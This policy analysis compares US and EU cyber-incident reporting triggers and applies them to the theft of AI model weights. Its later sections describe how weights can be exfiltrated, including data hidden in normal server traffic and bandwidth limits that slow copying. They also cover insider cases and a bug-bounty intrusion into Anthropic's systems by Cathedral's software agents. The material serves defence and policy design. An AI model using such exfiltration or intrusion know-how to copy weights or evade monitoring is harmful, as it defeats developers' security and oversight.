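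A company can file before it has all the facts. It must then amend the form within four business days of learning information it lacked at first, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*. A data vendor's guide, *Cybersecurity Incidents*, cites River Financial Corp, which filed under Item 1.05 on 25 June 2026 and then amended it three times. Companies can also announce an incident voluntarily under Item 8.01, a general heading for other events. Upbound Group did so in 2026, stating that its incidents were not material on the facts it had and that it would reconsider if those facts changed.

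Item 1.05 was still in use in the summer of 2026, but it has powerful opponents. Two Republican commissioners opposed the rule in 2023, and a DLA Piper analysis on LexBlog attributes its uncertain future partly to the Republican majority that now controls the SEC. A joint petition to rescind Item 1.05 had drawn comments by May 2025, according to the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, asked for views on reforming Regulation S-K, the wider set of disclosure rules that includes the 2023 changes.

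Five banking and securities associations replied in April. They asked the SEC to rescind, or at least narrow, both Item 1.05 and Item 106, which requires yearly disclosures about how a company manages cyber risk, according to the summary in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026). ICBA (2026), the community banks' association and a signatory, says one reason was that detailed disclosures can give attackers a roadmap. That objection has some force against publishing details, but much less against a confidential call to a regulator.

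ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026) reports that, if the SEC kept Item 106, the associations wanted its definition of a cybersecurity incident to follow the "impact-based" bank rule. The SEC's definition, much like the federal definition of an incident, covers an unauthorised occurrence that "jeopardizes" information or systems, and relies on materiality to limit which incidents companies must disclose. Under the bank rule's wording, an occurrence would have to cause actual harm before a company considered whether it was material. The SEC's proposal of 13 November 2026 to amend Regulation S-K concerns executive pay, not this definition.

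### New York's wider starting point

New York's Department of Financial Services has had a reporting rule since 2017 for the banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses (23 NYCRR Part 500, section 500.17). The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC quoted the version in force in 2021, which required notice "as promptly as possible but in no event later than 72 hours" after a company determined that a cybersecurity event had occurred. Some banks wanted the federal deadline to match it. The federal regulators replied that New York's regulation came with heavier paperwork, including a yearly certificate of compliance.

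The two rules also start from different events. New York's definition of a cybersecurity event includes attempts to gain unauthorised access, even unsuccessful ones. A company must report an event if it is reasonably likely to do material harm to a material part of the company's normal operations, or if the company must notify another government body about it. The department's November 2023 amendments kept both grounds and added a third, the deployment of ransomware within a material part of the company's systems. They also require companies to report any extortion payment within 24 hours. The last of the amendments, which took effect in November 2025, cover login security and equipment inventories and don't affect the reporting trigger.

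New York's wording could therefore cover the bank whose payment password was stolen. The theft can count as an event before the criminals read or damage anything, and the likelihood of a shutdown can make it reportable. New York can omit a requirement of actual harm because the second part of its test excludes trivial cases. Most commenters on the federal proposal had wanted "potential harm" removed to prevent over-reporting, and New York's test is another way to prevent it.

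### The regulator's own breach

In February 2025 the OCC discovered an intruder in its own email. It had to follow the information-security policy for federal agencies, which counts potential access as a breach, rather than the rule it applies to banks.

On 11 February, Microsoft, which hosts the OCC's mailboxes, reported unusual activity between them and a service account, a type of account normally used by software rather than a person. The account had administrator's rights, and someone was signing in to it through a commercial service that hides a user's location. The OCC (2025) said in its letter to bank chief executives that it confirmed on 12 February that the activity was unauthorised and reported it to CISA.

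The OCC (2025) first told the public about the intrusion on 26 February, before it knew how much the intruder had learned. It said there was no indication of any impact on the financial sector "at this time". Staff and outside specialists then reviewed the emails and found highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks. On 7 April the OCC determined that this was a "major incident", the category that requires notice to Congress, and it notified Congress the next day. The OCC (2025) said it based this finding on the contents of the messages reviewed by then and made it in consultation with the Treasury.

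CISA therefore heard about the breach 55 days before Congress did. The word "potentially" in the federal definition of a breach made little difference to the date, because the OCC confirmed the access within a day of the alert. It mattered much more that the OCC didn't have to establish what was in the emails before reporting. No trigger could have produced a report before Microsoft noticed the activity, and by then the intruder had been reading emails for a long time. WBK's *OCC Reports Major Cybersecurity Breach to Congress* dates the access from May 2024, while Tech Monitor, relaying Bloomberg, dates it from June 2023. Both put the number of emails at about 150,000.

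The table applies each trigger to the same facts. In the last three rows, the victim is hypothetically a listed bank with a New York licence.

| Trigger | Did the breach meet it, or would it? | When was, or would be, the report due? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal report to CISA | Yes | The OCC reported on 12 February |
| Federal notice to Congress | Yes, once the OCC judged it a major incident | The OCC gave notice on 8 April |
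| 2021 bank rule | Probably not, because email and banking services kept working | Perhaps never |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Yes, if the contents would matter to a reasonable shareholder | By 11 April, if the bank decided this on 7 April |
| New York 500.17 | Yes, if material harm to operations was likely or another authority had to hear | Within 72 hours of determining this |

The bank would have met the first step of the 2021 rule as soon as it knew that an outsider had read its mail, because the mail was no longer confidential. It would have had difficulty meeting the second. The OCC disabled the intruder's account and reset all the credentials in its Microsoft system, which inconveniences staff but is hardly a material disruption of banking. If the bank had needed to disconnect a core system to remove the intruder, it would have met the second step too.

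The older guidance might have required a report if the emails contained sensitive customer information. But on 14 April, two months after confirming the breach, the OCC was still trying to find out whether any bank customers' information had been compromised. A bank at the same stage of its inquiry could have said it wasn't yet aware of any access to customer information.

A theft of secrets can still disrupt an organisation later because of how others respond. After the news broke, some large banks shared less information with the OCC because they feared that criminals could use the stolen material for targeted attacks or extortion, according to Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack*. This could be a serious loss for a supervisor that depends on information from banks. A commercial bank might face similar disruption if large depositors left, which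 could bring the breach within the 2021 rule. In February, however, the bank would have had no good basis for predicting this, since it wouldn't yet have known what the intruder had read. Several banks supervised by the OCC were in a worse position because they weren't fully informed about the breach's impact until the press reports in April, according to Bloomberg interviews cited in The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns*.

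## Rules that presume access unless it can be ruled out

If a bank never learns whether an intruder read its files, the 36-hour rule may never require a report. Under rules from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the SEC and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the same uncertainty usually leads to a report or a notice. The FTC and HHS rules rely on a presumption of access, which treats data as accessed or taken unless the organisation can show otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation, so the data is still treated as accessed or taken if the evidence is inconclusive.

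An investigation into a suspected intrusion can prove that the intruder reached the data, prove that he didn't, or prove neither. The table shows what each kind of trigger requires in each case.

| What the investigation establishes | Confirmed-access trigger | Presumption of access | Potential-access trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder reached the data | Report | Report | Report |
| The intruder did not reach the data | No report | No report | Report, because the event that exposed the data still happened |
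| Nobody can tell | No report | Report | Report |

A presumption of access and a confirmed-access trigger lead to different results only when nobody can tell whether access occurred, as happens when a developer's logs have gaps. Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes practical sense because it owns the systems, decides what the logs record and chooses how long to keep them. A regulator that had to prove access would depend on records the developer controls. Poor logs can spare a developer from reporting under a confirmed-access trigger, whereas a presumption requires it to report unless its logs are good enough to rule access out.

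### How the Safeguards Rule works

The FTC oversees data security at financial companies that bank regulators don't cover. *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information*, known as the Safeguards Rule and published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists mortgage brokers, payday lenders, tax preparers and car dealers that lease vehicles for more than 90 days among these companies. The rule's reporting duty took effect on 13 May 2024.

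Suppose a mortgage broker keeps 800 borrowers' files on a server, and an outsider signs in to it with an employee's password. The broker must report a "notification event", which the rule defines as "acquisition of unencrypted customer information without the authorization of the individual" concerned. Customer information covers almost any private financial detail that identifies a person, including the fact that they are a customer.

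If the outsider took only encrypted files, the broker has nothing to report unless "the encryption key was accessed by an unauthorized person", in which case the rule treats the files as unencrypted. This closes the gap that Kesari studied in state laws but leaves a smaller one. The presumption applies to access to unencrypted information, and the rule has no similar one for keys, so a broker that can't tell whether the outsider reached the key could argue that it still has nothing to report.

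If the files were unencrypted, unauthorised access is presumed to be acquisition unless the broker has "reliable evidence" that there "has not been, or could not reasonably have been, unauthorized acquisition". The broker could show that no acquisition happened, for example with a complete log in which the outsider opened only the office calendar, or that none was reasonably possible, for example because the stolen password opened a list of file names but none of the files. A statement that the broker found no sign of copying would be weak evidence if its server kept no record of copying.

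The broker must report the event only if it involves the information of at least 500 consumers, so a broker with 300 exposed files need not report. The notice is due "as soon as possible, and no later than 30 days after discovery". Discovery means the first day on which any employee, officer or agent, other than the culprit, knows of the event. If a help-desk worker finds out on 1 March, the broker has until 31 March, even if its managers first hear of it on 20 March.

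Companies give notice through a short online form that lists the types of information involved, the dates if the company can determine them, a general description, and the number of people "affected or potentially affected". In the Federal Trade Commission's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023), which adopted the reporting duty, staff estimated that about 115 institutions a year would report, each spending five hours and $330. They started from a count of 108 financial companies that suffered breaches in 2019.

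The FTC also said that it would enter the reports in a public database. The police can ask the FTC to delay publication, but the company still has to notify the FTC on time. A rule on model weights would also need to let the regulator receive a report before the public does, since other thieves could learn from a public notice that a copy exists.

### Why the FTC dropped its misuse test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) originally proposed a trigger that depended on consequences. Its *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) would have required a company to report an event once it determined that misuse of customer information "has occurred or is reasonably likely" and that the event had affected, or might reasonably have affected, at least 1,000 consumers.

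Several trade associations wanted a still narrower trigger, with companies reporting only when consumers had suffered harm or probably would. Some warned that reports would otherwise overwhelm the FTC. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, wanted companies to report whether or not misuse was likely, because that would spare them a difficult assessment and prevent them from using it to avoid reporting.

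The Federal Trade Commission agreed with EPIC about the misuse test. It wrote that "misuse" was ambiguous because the proposal left unclear whether taking or altering the data would count. Honest companies would have struggled to apply the test, and others could have avoided reporting by underestimating the likelihood of misuse. The FTC accepted the industry's argument about encrypted data, reasoning that encryption makes harm extremely unlikely while the key is safe.

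The FTC also lowered the threshold from 1,000 consumers to 500, matching its own health-data rule and HIPAA, the health-privacy law. Staff expected this to add about five reports a year. The average financial breach in 2019 involved more than 930,000 consumers, far above either threshold.

Two securities and banking associations, SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute, asked for the 30 days to start later, on the day a company "determines" that an event has occurred. They preferred that verb, which the bank regulators had chosen, because it "connotes a higher standard of certainty" than discovery. The FTC refused. It expected the two dates to be close, because companies would quickly decide whether someone had acquired unencrypted data and how many people were affected. That is optimistic for a skilled intrusion, but the presumption makes it more realistic because a company that knows of the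 access doesn't have to establish what the intruder did with that access.

The car dealers' association argued that compelling a company to report breaches so that the government can enforce the law against it raises concerns under the First Amendment and perhaps the Fifth, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. AI developers might raise the same objection. The FTC replied to the association that many federal agencies and most states already require such reports. It acknowledged that a breach doesn't prove a violation, but declined to list the facts that might lead to enforcement. A presumption of access gives companies more reason to worry, because a report that access can't be ruled out may also reveal inadequate logs, and the Safeguards Rule requires companies to log authorised users' activity.

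The bank regulators and the FTC received similar complaints about over-reporting but reached opposite conclusions, largely because they wanted reports about different kinds of incidents. A bank usually notices an outage immediately, but a company may never be sure that an unauthorized person has its customer data.

### What counts as access

Access triggers the presumption, so how broadly the presumption applies depends on what access means. The FTC took its explanation from its earlier Health Breach Notification Rule of 2009, where access is "the opportunity to view the data" and acquisition is "the actual viewing or reading of the data".

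The Federal Trade Commission repeated two examples from 2009. In one, an employee opens a person's health record by mistake and logs off without reading it, so there is access without acquisition. In the other, an employee loses a laptop in a public place, which raises the presumption because strangers could view the information. The company can rebut it by showing, for instance, that it recovered the laptop and that a forensic examination found that no files had been opened. Under M-17-12, the loss of the laptop would still count as a breach.

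The laptop example brings the presumption close to a potential-access trigger because nobody has to prove that a stranger switched the machine on. If the same reasoning applied to the engineer's stolen login, the thief had access for as long as the login worked, and the developer would have to report because the gaps in the logs would prevent it from rebutting the presumption.

The rule's text is less clear. It defines a "security event" as one "resulting in unauthorized access", which suggests that someone got in, but it doesn't define access. A company could argue that a stolen password gives no access until somebody uses it. The FTC's explanation supports the opposite reading, but it appears in the notice that accompanied the rule rather than in the regulation. A legislature that wanted a presumption to cover stolen logins could avoid this dispute by defining access to include possession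 of a working login.

### Likely access under Regulation S-P

The SEC's Regulation S-P protects customers of brokers, fund companies, investment advisers and transfer agents (firms that keep records of who owns a company's shares). The SEC amended it in 2024 to require these firms to notify affected customers. The relevant section does not require a matching report to the SEC, but it deals with uncertainty in more detail than the Safeguards Rule does.

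eCFR's *Procedures to safeguard customer information* sets out the current text. A firm must notify each person whose sensitive information "was, or is reasonably likely to have been, accessed or used without authorization". It has 30 days from the time it becomes aware that unauthorised access has occurred or is reasonably likely to have occurred. The Attorney General can extend this for reasons of national security or public safety.

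"Reasonably likely" requires more than a possibility. A broker that finds its customer database for sale on a criminal forum can conclude that access was likely before it works out how the thief got in. A broker that knows only that criminals had a password for an hour could defend either conclusion. Regulation S-P therefore applies earlier than a confirmed-access trigger but later than OMB's "potentially accesses".

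A firm may also know that an intruder entered a system but not whose records he opened. It must then notify everyone whose sensitive information "resides in the customer information system" that he entered or probably entered. Suppose a brokerage keeps 40,000 customers' records in one system, and its logs show that an intruder was there overnight but not which records he read. It must write to all 40,000 customers. If it can reasonably determine that he never touched the records of 15,000, it may leave them out. A brokerage with poor logs may therefore have to send letters and explanations to customers who may have lost nothing.

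The same approach would suit a storage system that holds several models. If a developer knew that an intruder had entered the system but not which weights they had opened, it would have to report every model stored there except those it could show weren't accessed.

Regulation S-P keeps a harm test as an exception to its notice requirement. A firm can skip the notice if it determines, after a reasonable investigation, that the information "has not been, and is not reasonably likely to be, used" in a way that causes substantial harm or inconvenience. If it doesn't investigate, or investigates and can't decide, it must notify. This default is sensible, but a firm that wants to avoid notifying many customers has a reason to conclude that harm is unlikely. The FTC had removed its own misuse test partly because companies could use it to avoid giving notice.

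The regulation is weaker where a service provider holds the data. Firms must take steps to ensure that their service providers alert them within 72 hours of becoming aware that a breach "has occurred resulting in unauthorized access" to a customer information system. A provider that only suspects access can therefore stay silent, and the firm may never learn of evidence that it would have had to act on if it showed access was likely. A law on model weights could have the same gap if a developer stored the weights on another company's cloud and only the developer had to act on uncertain evidence.

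### Two tests for banks, and Europe's possible loss

The bank regulators' 2005 guidance on customer information sets separate tests for notifying the regulator and notifying customers. Banks must tell the regulator about "an incident involving unauthorized access to or use of sensitive customer information", as the Federal Trade Commission quotes it. They should notify customers only "when warranted", meaning that misuse has occurred or is reasonably possible. A bank therefore reports access to the regulator without having to find harm, and assesses the danger to customers afterwards.

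The guidance contains no presumption, however. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the FTC's presumption matches the agency's health-data rule and HIPAA but differs from state breach laws and the bank regulators' guidelines. A bank that can't establish whether anyone got into its customer records therefore has no presumption to apply, while a mortgage lender under the FTC, holding much the same information, has one at least for whether access led to acquisition.

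The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms, allows for uncertainty at a later stage, after access has been established. Under its incident criteria, successful, malicious and unauthorised access to a firm's systems can make an incident major, and therefore reportable to the supervisor, if the access may result in data losses, even if the firm doesn't know whether any data was taken.

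Applied to model weights, DORA's criteria would require a report when a developer finds an intruder inside the store and can't tell whether he copied a file. They would probably not cover the stolen login, because nobody knows whether the thief signed in. The criteria also require the access to be "malicious", so they might not cover a contractor who opens the store out of curiosity, though he could copy the weights as easily as a spy could.

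### Health records before and after 2013

HHS tried a harm threshold before it adopted a presumption. Its breach rule applies to hospitals, doctors, health insurers and their contractors under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). In 2009 Congress required them to give notice of breaches. It defined a breach as unauthorised acquisition, access, use or disclosure that "compromises the security or privacy" of health information, but didn't explain what "compromises" meant.

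HHS (2009) interpreted the statute's phrase "compromises the security or privacy" in an interim rule as "poses a significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm to the individual". Many commenters had asked for a harm threshold, arguing that it would match many state laws. Without one, they said, patients would receive many notices about harmless events and might panic or spend money on protection they didn't need. HHS agreed that the statute allowed a harm test, and cited an earlier OMB memorandum under which federal agencies weighed likely harm when deciding whether to notify people.

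HHS included a risk-of-harm test in its definition of a breach. If a hospital judged the risk insignificant, there was no breach, and the hospital did not have to tell its patients or HHS. If HHS had required a report before the assessment, as OMB now does, it would have seen the doubtful cases.

In January 2013 HHS replaced the threshold, and organisations had to comply by 23 September. The current text, in eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, treats a use or disclosure that breaks the privacy rules as a breach unless the organisation demonstrates "a low probability that the protected health information has been compromised". The organisation must assess at least four factors:

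- the nature and extent of the information, including how easily someone could work out whom it describes
- who used the information or received it
- whether anyone "actually acquired or viewed" it
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk

HHS's main stated reason for replacing the harm standard was that some people had read it as setting "a much higher threshold for breach notification than we intended" (quoted in *At long last HHS unveils modifications to the HIPAA privacy security enforcement*, 2013). The National Law Review's *Data breach analysis changes under new HIPAA rule* adds that the old standard often led to subjective and inconsistent findings about what amounted to harm.

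HHS had already covered the four factors in 2009. It told organisations to consider who received the information, what it contained and what they had done to limit the danger, and gave a recovered laptop with unopened files as an example. Organisations had originally used these factors to estimate how badly a patient might suffer, but under the new version they had to use them to show that the information was probably safe. The table applies both versions to four cases. The answers are interpretations of the rules, and the first and third cases adapt examples from 2009.

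| What happened | Notice under the 2009 threshold? | Notice since 2013? |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen laptop comes back, and an examination shows that nobody opened the files | Probably not | Probably not |
| A laptop with unencrypted diagnoses and Social Security numbers never comes back | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger receives and reads a list of people who have been hospital patients, with no details of their treatment | Perhaps not, because the list might not cause significant harm | Probably, because he has seen the information |
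| An intruder had a night inside a billing system, and no log shows which records he opened | It depends on the hospital's estimate of the harm | Yes, unless other evidence shows that compromise is unlikely |

Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. The law firm Wiley's *Summary of the New HIPAA/HITECH Omnibus Regulation* predicted that the conclusion about notice would be the same "in most but clearly not all situations". Bloomberg Law's *HIPAA Omnibus Rule Reshapes Landscape for Health Care Privacy, Security Compliance* warned that organisations might still struggle to determine whether information had been compromised, and called the new burden of proof the one clear change. But the burden probably dates from 2009, because the paragraph of the regulation that makes the organisation prove an event was not a breach shows no amendment from 2013. At first, though, a hospital only had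 to show that the harm would be minor.

These similarities also limit what anyone could learn by counting reports before and after September 2013. If most incidents come out the same way under both tests, the change can affect only a minority, and a rise in hacking or electronic record use could easily hide or exaggerate its effect. HHS changed its privacy, security and enforcement rules in the same package, which might have altered reporting on its own. The department's figures also omit the incidents that hospitals judged harmless before 2013, because nobody reported them. A better study would apply the later test to hospitals' internal risk assessments from the earlier period. Without one, the HIPAA case is good evidence that a regulator found its own harm threshold hard to apply consistently, but weak evidence of how many extra reports a presumption produces.

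Unlike the Safeguards Rule, HIPAA also requires organisations to report small breaches. If a breach involves 500 or more people, the organisation must notify HHS at the same time as the patients, within 60 days of discovery. It records smaller breaches in a log and sends that to HHS within 60 days of the end of the year. A company covered by the Safeguards Rule with 499 affected customers reports nothing to the FTC. An AI law could use HIPAA's arrangement for doubtful cases, with prompt reports for the most dangerous models and a periodic log for the rest.

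### What a developer would have to prove

Suppose a rule presumed that model weights had been copied whenever someone stole a login to the weight store. The developer would then have to show that the thief hadn't copied the weights or couldn't have.

The second kind of proof is easier when the weights are large. Suppose they fill two terabytes, and the store's outbound connection is capped at 100 megabits a second. At most 45 gigabytes, or about 2% of the file, could have left by that route during the hour in which the stolen login worked. If the developer can prove that the cap was working and that the thief had no other way to move the data out, it has evidence that a full copy could not reasonably have left, even if its access logs have gaps. A developer without such a cap would need a complete record of outbound traffic. The presumption would give developers a reason to adopt a security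 measure that is useful anyway.

Under a presumption of access, a developer would also still have to report a breach if the intruder deleted the logs. If only confirmed access had to be reported, deleting them might remove the duty to report.

A presumption of access helps only if the developer notices the event that triggers it, and the two American rules treat unnoticed events differently. Under the FTC's Safeguards Rule, the reporting period starts on the day somebody at the company knows of the event. Under HIPAA, it can also start on the day the organisation would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". If a developer's monitoring system raises an alarm about the weight store and nobody looks at it for two months, the period might not start under the Safeguards Rule's wording until someone does, while under HIPAA's it could start on or soon after the day of the alarm. Combining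 a presumption with the Safeguards Rule's wording gives a company a reason to leave alarms unread, since each one it investigates might create a duty to report.

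## Why weight theft and unauthorised use are hard to confirm

A developer that suspects a theft of model weights can check three main kinds of record: who opened the weight store, how much data left the network, and which accounts queried the model. Larger gaps in these records mean that more investigations will end without establishing whether a theft occurred, which makes it more important whether the law requires developers to report unresolved cases.

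### What a developer can see

The access log of a weight store records which account opened which file, when, and from which machine. If an engineer's account reads a complete set of weights at three in the morning from a machine she has never used, the security team has good evidence of unauthorised access. But the log does not show who was using the account. If a thief works through the engineer's own computer during her normal hours, the entries look the same as if she had opened the file herself. If the engineer is the thief, the log shows only that she opened a file she had permission to open.

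Network monitoring records how much data left and where it went. Because most traffic is encrypted, a security team may learn that two terabytes went to an unfamiliar address without learning what they contained. The team would have to infer the contents from the size of the transfer and from what the access log recorded at the same time.

Usage records are the most detailed of the three. For each query, they can include the account, payment details, internet address, prompt and answer. They cover only the services that the developer or its partners run, so they do not include queries to a stolen copy.

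RAND's 2024 study of weight security listed 38 general ways to steal weights. It recommended keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can open them. These measures make theft harder. They also make it easier to confirm, because investigators have fewer places to search and fewer legitimate log entries to explain. In May 2025 Anthropic said that it required two people to approve access to its weights. Under that rule, an insider would have to involve a colleague, who could later tell investigators what the insider requested and the reason they gave.

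### How far size helps

Model weights are much larger than most data worth stealing, such as passwords or customer lists, and those of a frontier model can take hours or days to send. The minimum transfer time in seconds is the file size in bits (bytes multiplied by eight) divided by the outbound rate in bits per second. The table extends the earlier example of a two-terabyte (2,000-gigabyte) file to other outbound rates.

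| Outbound rate | Time to send the whole file | Share sent in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | All of it |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4 hours 27 minutes | 22.5% |
| 100 megabits a second | 1 day 20 hours | 2.25% |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 0.2% |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 0.02% |

If the engineer's stolen login worked for an hour, theft remains possible in the first row, but the other rows rule out a full copy by that route. Limiting the outbound rate also gives the developer time to react. When Anthropic announced stronger security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced preliminary limits on the data leaving the systems that hold its weights. It expected eventually to make these limits low enough that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed.

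The calculation assumes that the thief takes the full two terabytes, which may not be necessary because developers and hobbyists routinely compress models with some loss of quality. A copy a quarter of the size would cut the 185 days in the last row to 46. At one megabit a second, the transfer would use less bandwidth than a typical video call. An alarm that catches a sudden transfer of two terabytes may miss the same amount spread over months, unless the weight store normally sends almost nothing outside.

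A developer may have legitimate reasons to copy its weights to new data centres and to the cloud companies that run its models for customers, so a transfer large enough to contain the weights may look routine if it goes to a partner's address. Each partner that holds a copy also needs its own limits and logs. Network measurements can't rule out theft by someone with physical access to the machines, because a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

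Someone who controls a server can hide stolen data in its normal traffic. In 2025, Roy Rinberg and colleagues tested a defence that checks whether the model would plausibly have produced the answers leaving the server. On an open model with 30 billion parameters, it reduced the data that could leave this way to less than 0.5% of what was otherwise possible, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. They estimated that this would slow the theft by more than 200 times, so one that would have taken a month would take over 16 years. The largest frontier models are much bigger than the ones they tested, and the method protects only the traffic it checks.

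Once a full copy has left, its size no longer helps, because nothing the thief then does with it crosses the developer's network.

### Insiders and missing records

Google had records of an insider's copying for many months before it looked at them. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to his US indictment. The files concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights. In early December 2023, Google noticed more uploads and questioned him. He said he had wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material.

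Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI company. It then searched his earlier network activity and found the first set of uploads, which had begun 19 months before. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Google could confirm the copying because it had kept the records, but it needed a reason to search them, which came partly from events outside the company.

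Insiders can take valuable knowledge without copying a file. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) mentions an FBI investigation of an engineer accused of recording OpenAI's internal meetings with a hidden device. If the accusation is true, file access logs would not have revealed the recording. Anthropic also acknowledged a limit in its 2025 security standard, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers it was meant to stop.

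Logs may also be deleted before anyone notices an intrusion. A White House memorandum of May 2026, M-26-14, requires federal agencies to keep security logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year, according to FedScoop's *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage*. A year is long enough for an intrusion noticed within weeks, but by one account the OCC's email intruder had been active for 20 months when Microsoft raised the alarm. An agency that kept its logs for exactly a year would have lost those from the first eight months.

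Microsoft lacked the records to explain a theft that it knew had happened. In May 2023 a group that American officials linked to China began reading email on Microsoft's servers, including the US commerce secretary's. The group forged logins with a Microsoft signing key, a secret number that proves a login is genuine. The intrusion reached 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The State Department discovered it in mid-June and alerted Microsoft. The department was able to detect it because it had paid for more detailed mailbox logs than many customers had, and had written its own alert for unusual access.

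Nobody established how the group got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft said that the group had probably taken it from a file created by a system crash in 2021, but that it no longer had logs with specific evidence of the theft. In March 2024 Microsoft corrected this account because it had not found any crash file containing the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that examined major intrusions, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider when the key was made.

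Model weights are much larger than a key, so their transfer is easier to detect, but a thief can then use them anywhere. The intruders who stole Microsoft's key had to use it on Microsoft's own servers, where a customer, the State Department, noticed the forged logins. Otherwise, Microsoft might have learned of the theft much later or not at all.

An intrusion at OpenAI shows how little may become public even when a developer knows that someone got in. Metz (2024) reported in the *New York Times* article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* that an intruder entered the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and took details from a forum where employees discussed the design of its technology. According to people familiar with the incident, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

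OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. They didn't tell the public, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI, because they believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach 15 months later, from the newspaper. The company could have been right about who the intruder was and how much he reached. But no outside authority had examined the evidence while it was fresh, so the public had only the company's judgement and the accounts of anonymous sources to rely on.

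### When the intruder explains what happened

A case from October 2026 suggests that it may be hard to establish what an intruder reached even when the intruder writes a report. Cathedral, an American security start-up, tested Anthropic's defences under a programme that pays outside researchers for finding weaknesses. Its software agents found routes into internal systems through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to Inc. Russia, which relays a *Washington Post* article.

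Cathedral said it had found routes to meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages about advanced models. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports that Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. Anthropic said it had informed federal officials. Big Bang News points out that Anthropic did not confirm the categories of information Cathedral listed. Anthropic complained that Cathedral had not disclosed all its activity, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

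Anthropic said, according to Inc. Russia, that its monitoring noticed Cathedral before the report arrived and that the researchers never reached source code or model weights. If both statements are correct, Anthropic's records were good enough to confirm access to some systems and rule out access to the most sensitive ones. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the logs. Cathedral also had a commercial interest in a dramatic finding, and Anthropic had one in a modest finding.

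Big Bang News reported that in July 2026 another group of researchers, from Hacktron AI, entered OpenAI's internal systems through flaws in its developer community and collected a reward. Researchers like these report their break-ins, so their cases are much more likely to become known than those of spies.

The same bias affects the known leaks of model weights. Meta gave its LLaMA weights to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. The Mistral model that leaked in January 2024 also appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the leaker, or someone they gave the file to, published it. A government or criminal group that wanted to use a model quietly would have no reason to publish it. The lack of a publicly confirmed theft of a current frontier model's weights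 is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

### Stolen credentials and contractors

Unauthorised use on a developer's own service is hard to confirm because the developer may not know who sent a query or whether that person had permission, even though it usually has a record of every query.

Many customers reach a model through an API key, a long password that their software sends with each query. If a thief uses a stolen key, the queries look to the developer as if they come from the paying customer. The customer may notice first, when its bill rises or its allowance runs out. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the news digest ClawBeat, reports that Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure listed illegally obtained API keys and stolen credit cards among the ways Chinese companies reached Claude.

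Access through a contractor can involve several companies' records. In the Mythos case of April 2026, a private online group used Anthropic's restricted model. An earlier leak that helped the group find the model came from a theft at Mercor, an AI training start-up, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic located the reported access in a vendor's systems. Mercor, the vendor and Anthropic might each have had part of the evidence without any of them having enough to recognise the intrusion.

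The reported access began on 7 April, according to VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*. Bloomberg published the story two weeks later, after seeing screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

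The journalists had therefore watched an unauthorised person use the model while Anthropic was still describing the matter as "a report claiming unauthorized access". That wording does not show whether Anthropic's monitoring had already detected the group. According to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), Bloomberg's source said that the group had used Mythos regularly, but not for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic could in principle check that claim against its usage records, once it knew which accounts to look at. If the group had copied the weights instead, nobody outside the group could have checked how it used the model.

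### Mass querying through false accounts

A company can use a rival's model to train its own without breaking into anything. In distillation, developers train a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. They often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but most forbid competitors from distilling their models. A competitor that can't open an account under its own name can still get access through thousands of fake accounts.

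Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, three Chinese companies, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries to Copy* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's figures, and the three companies had not replied to Fox News when it reported the accusation.

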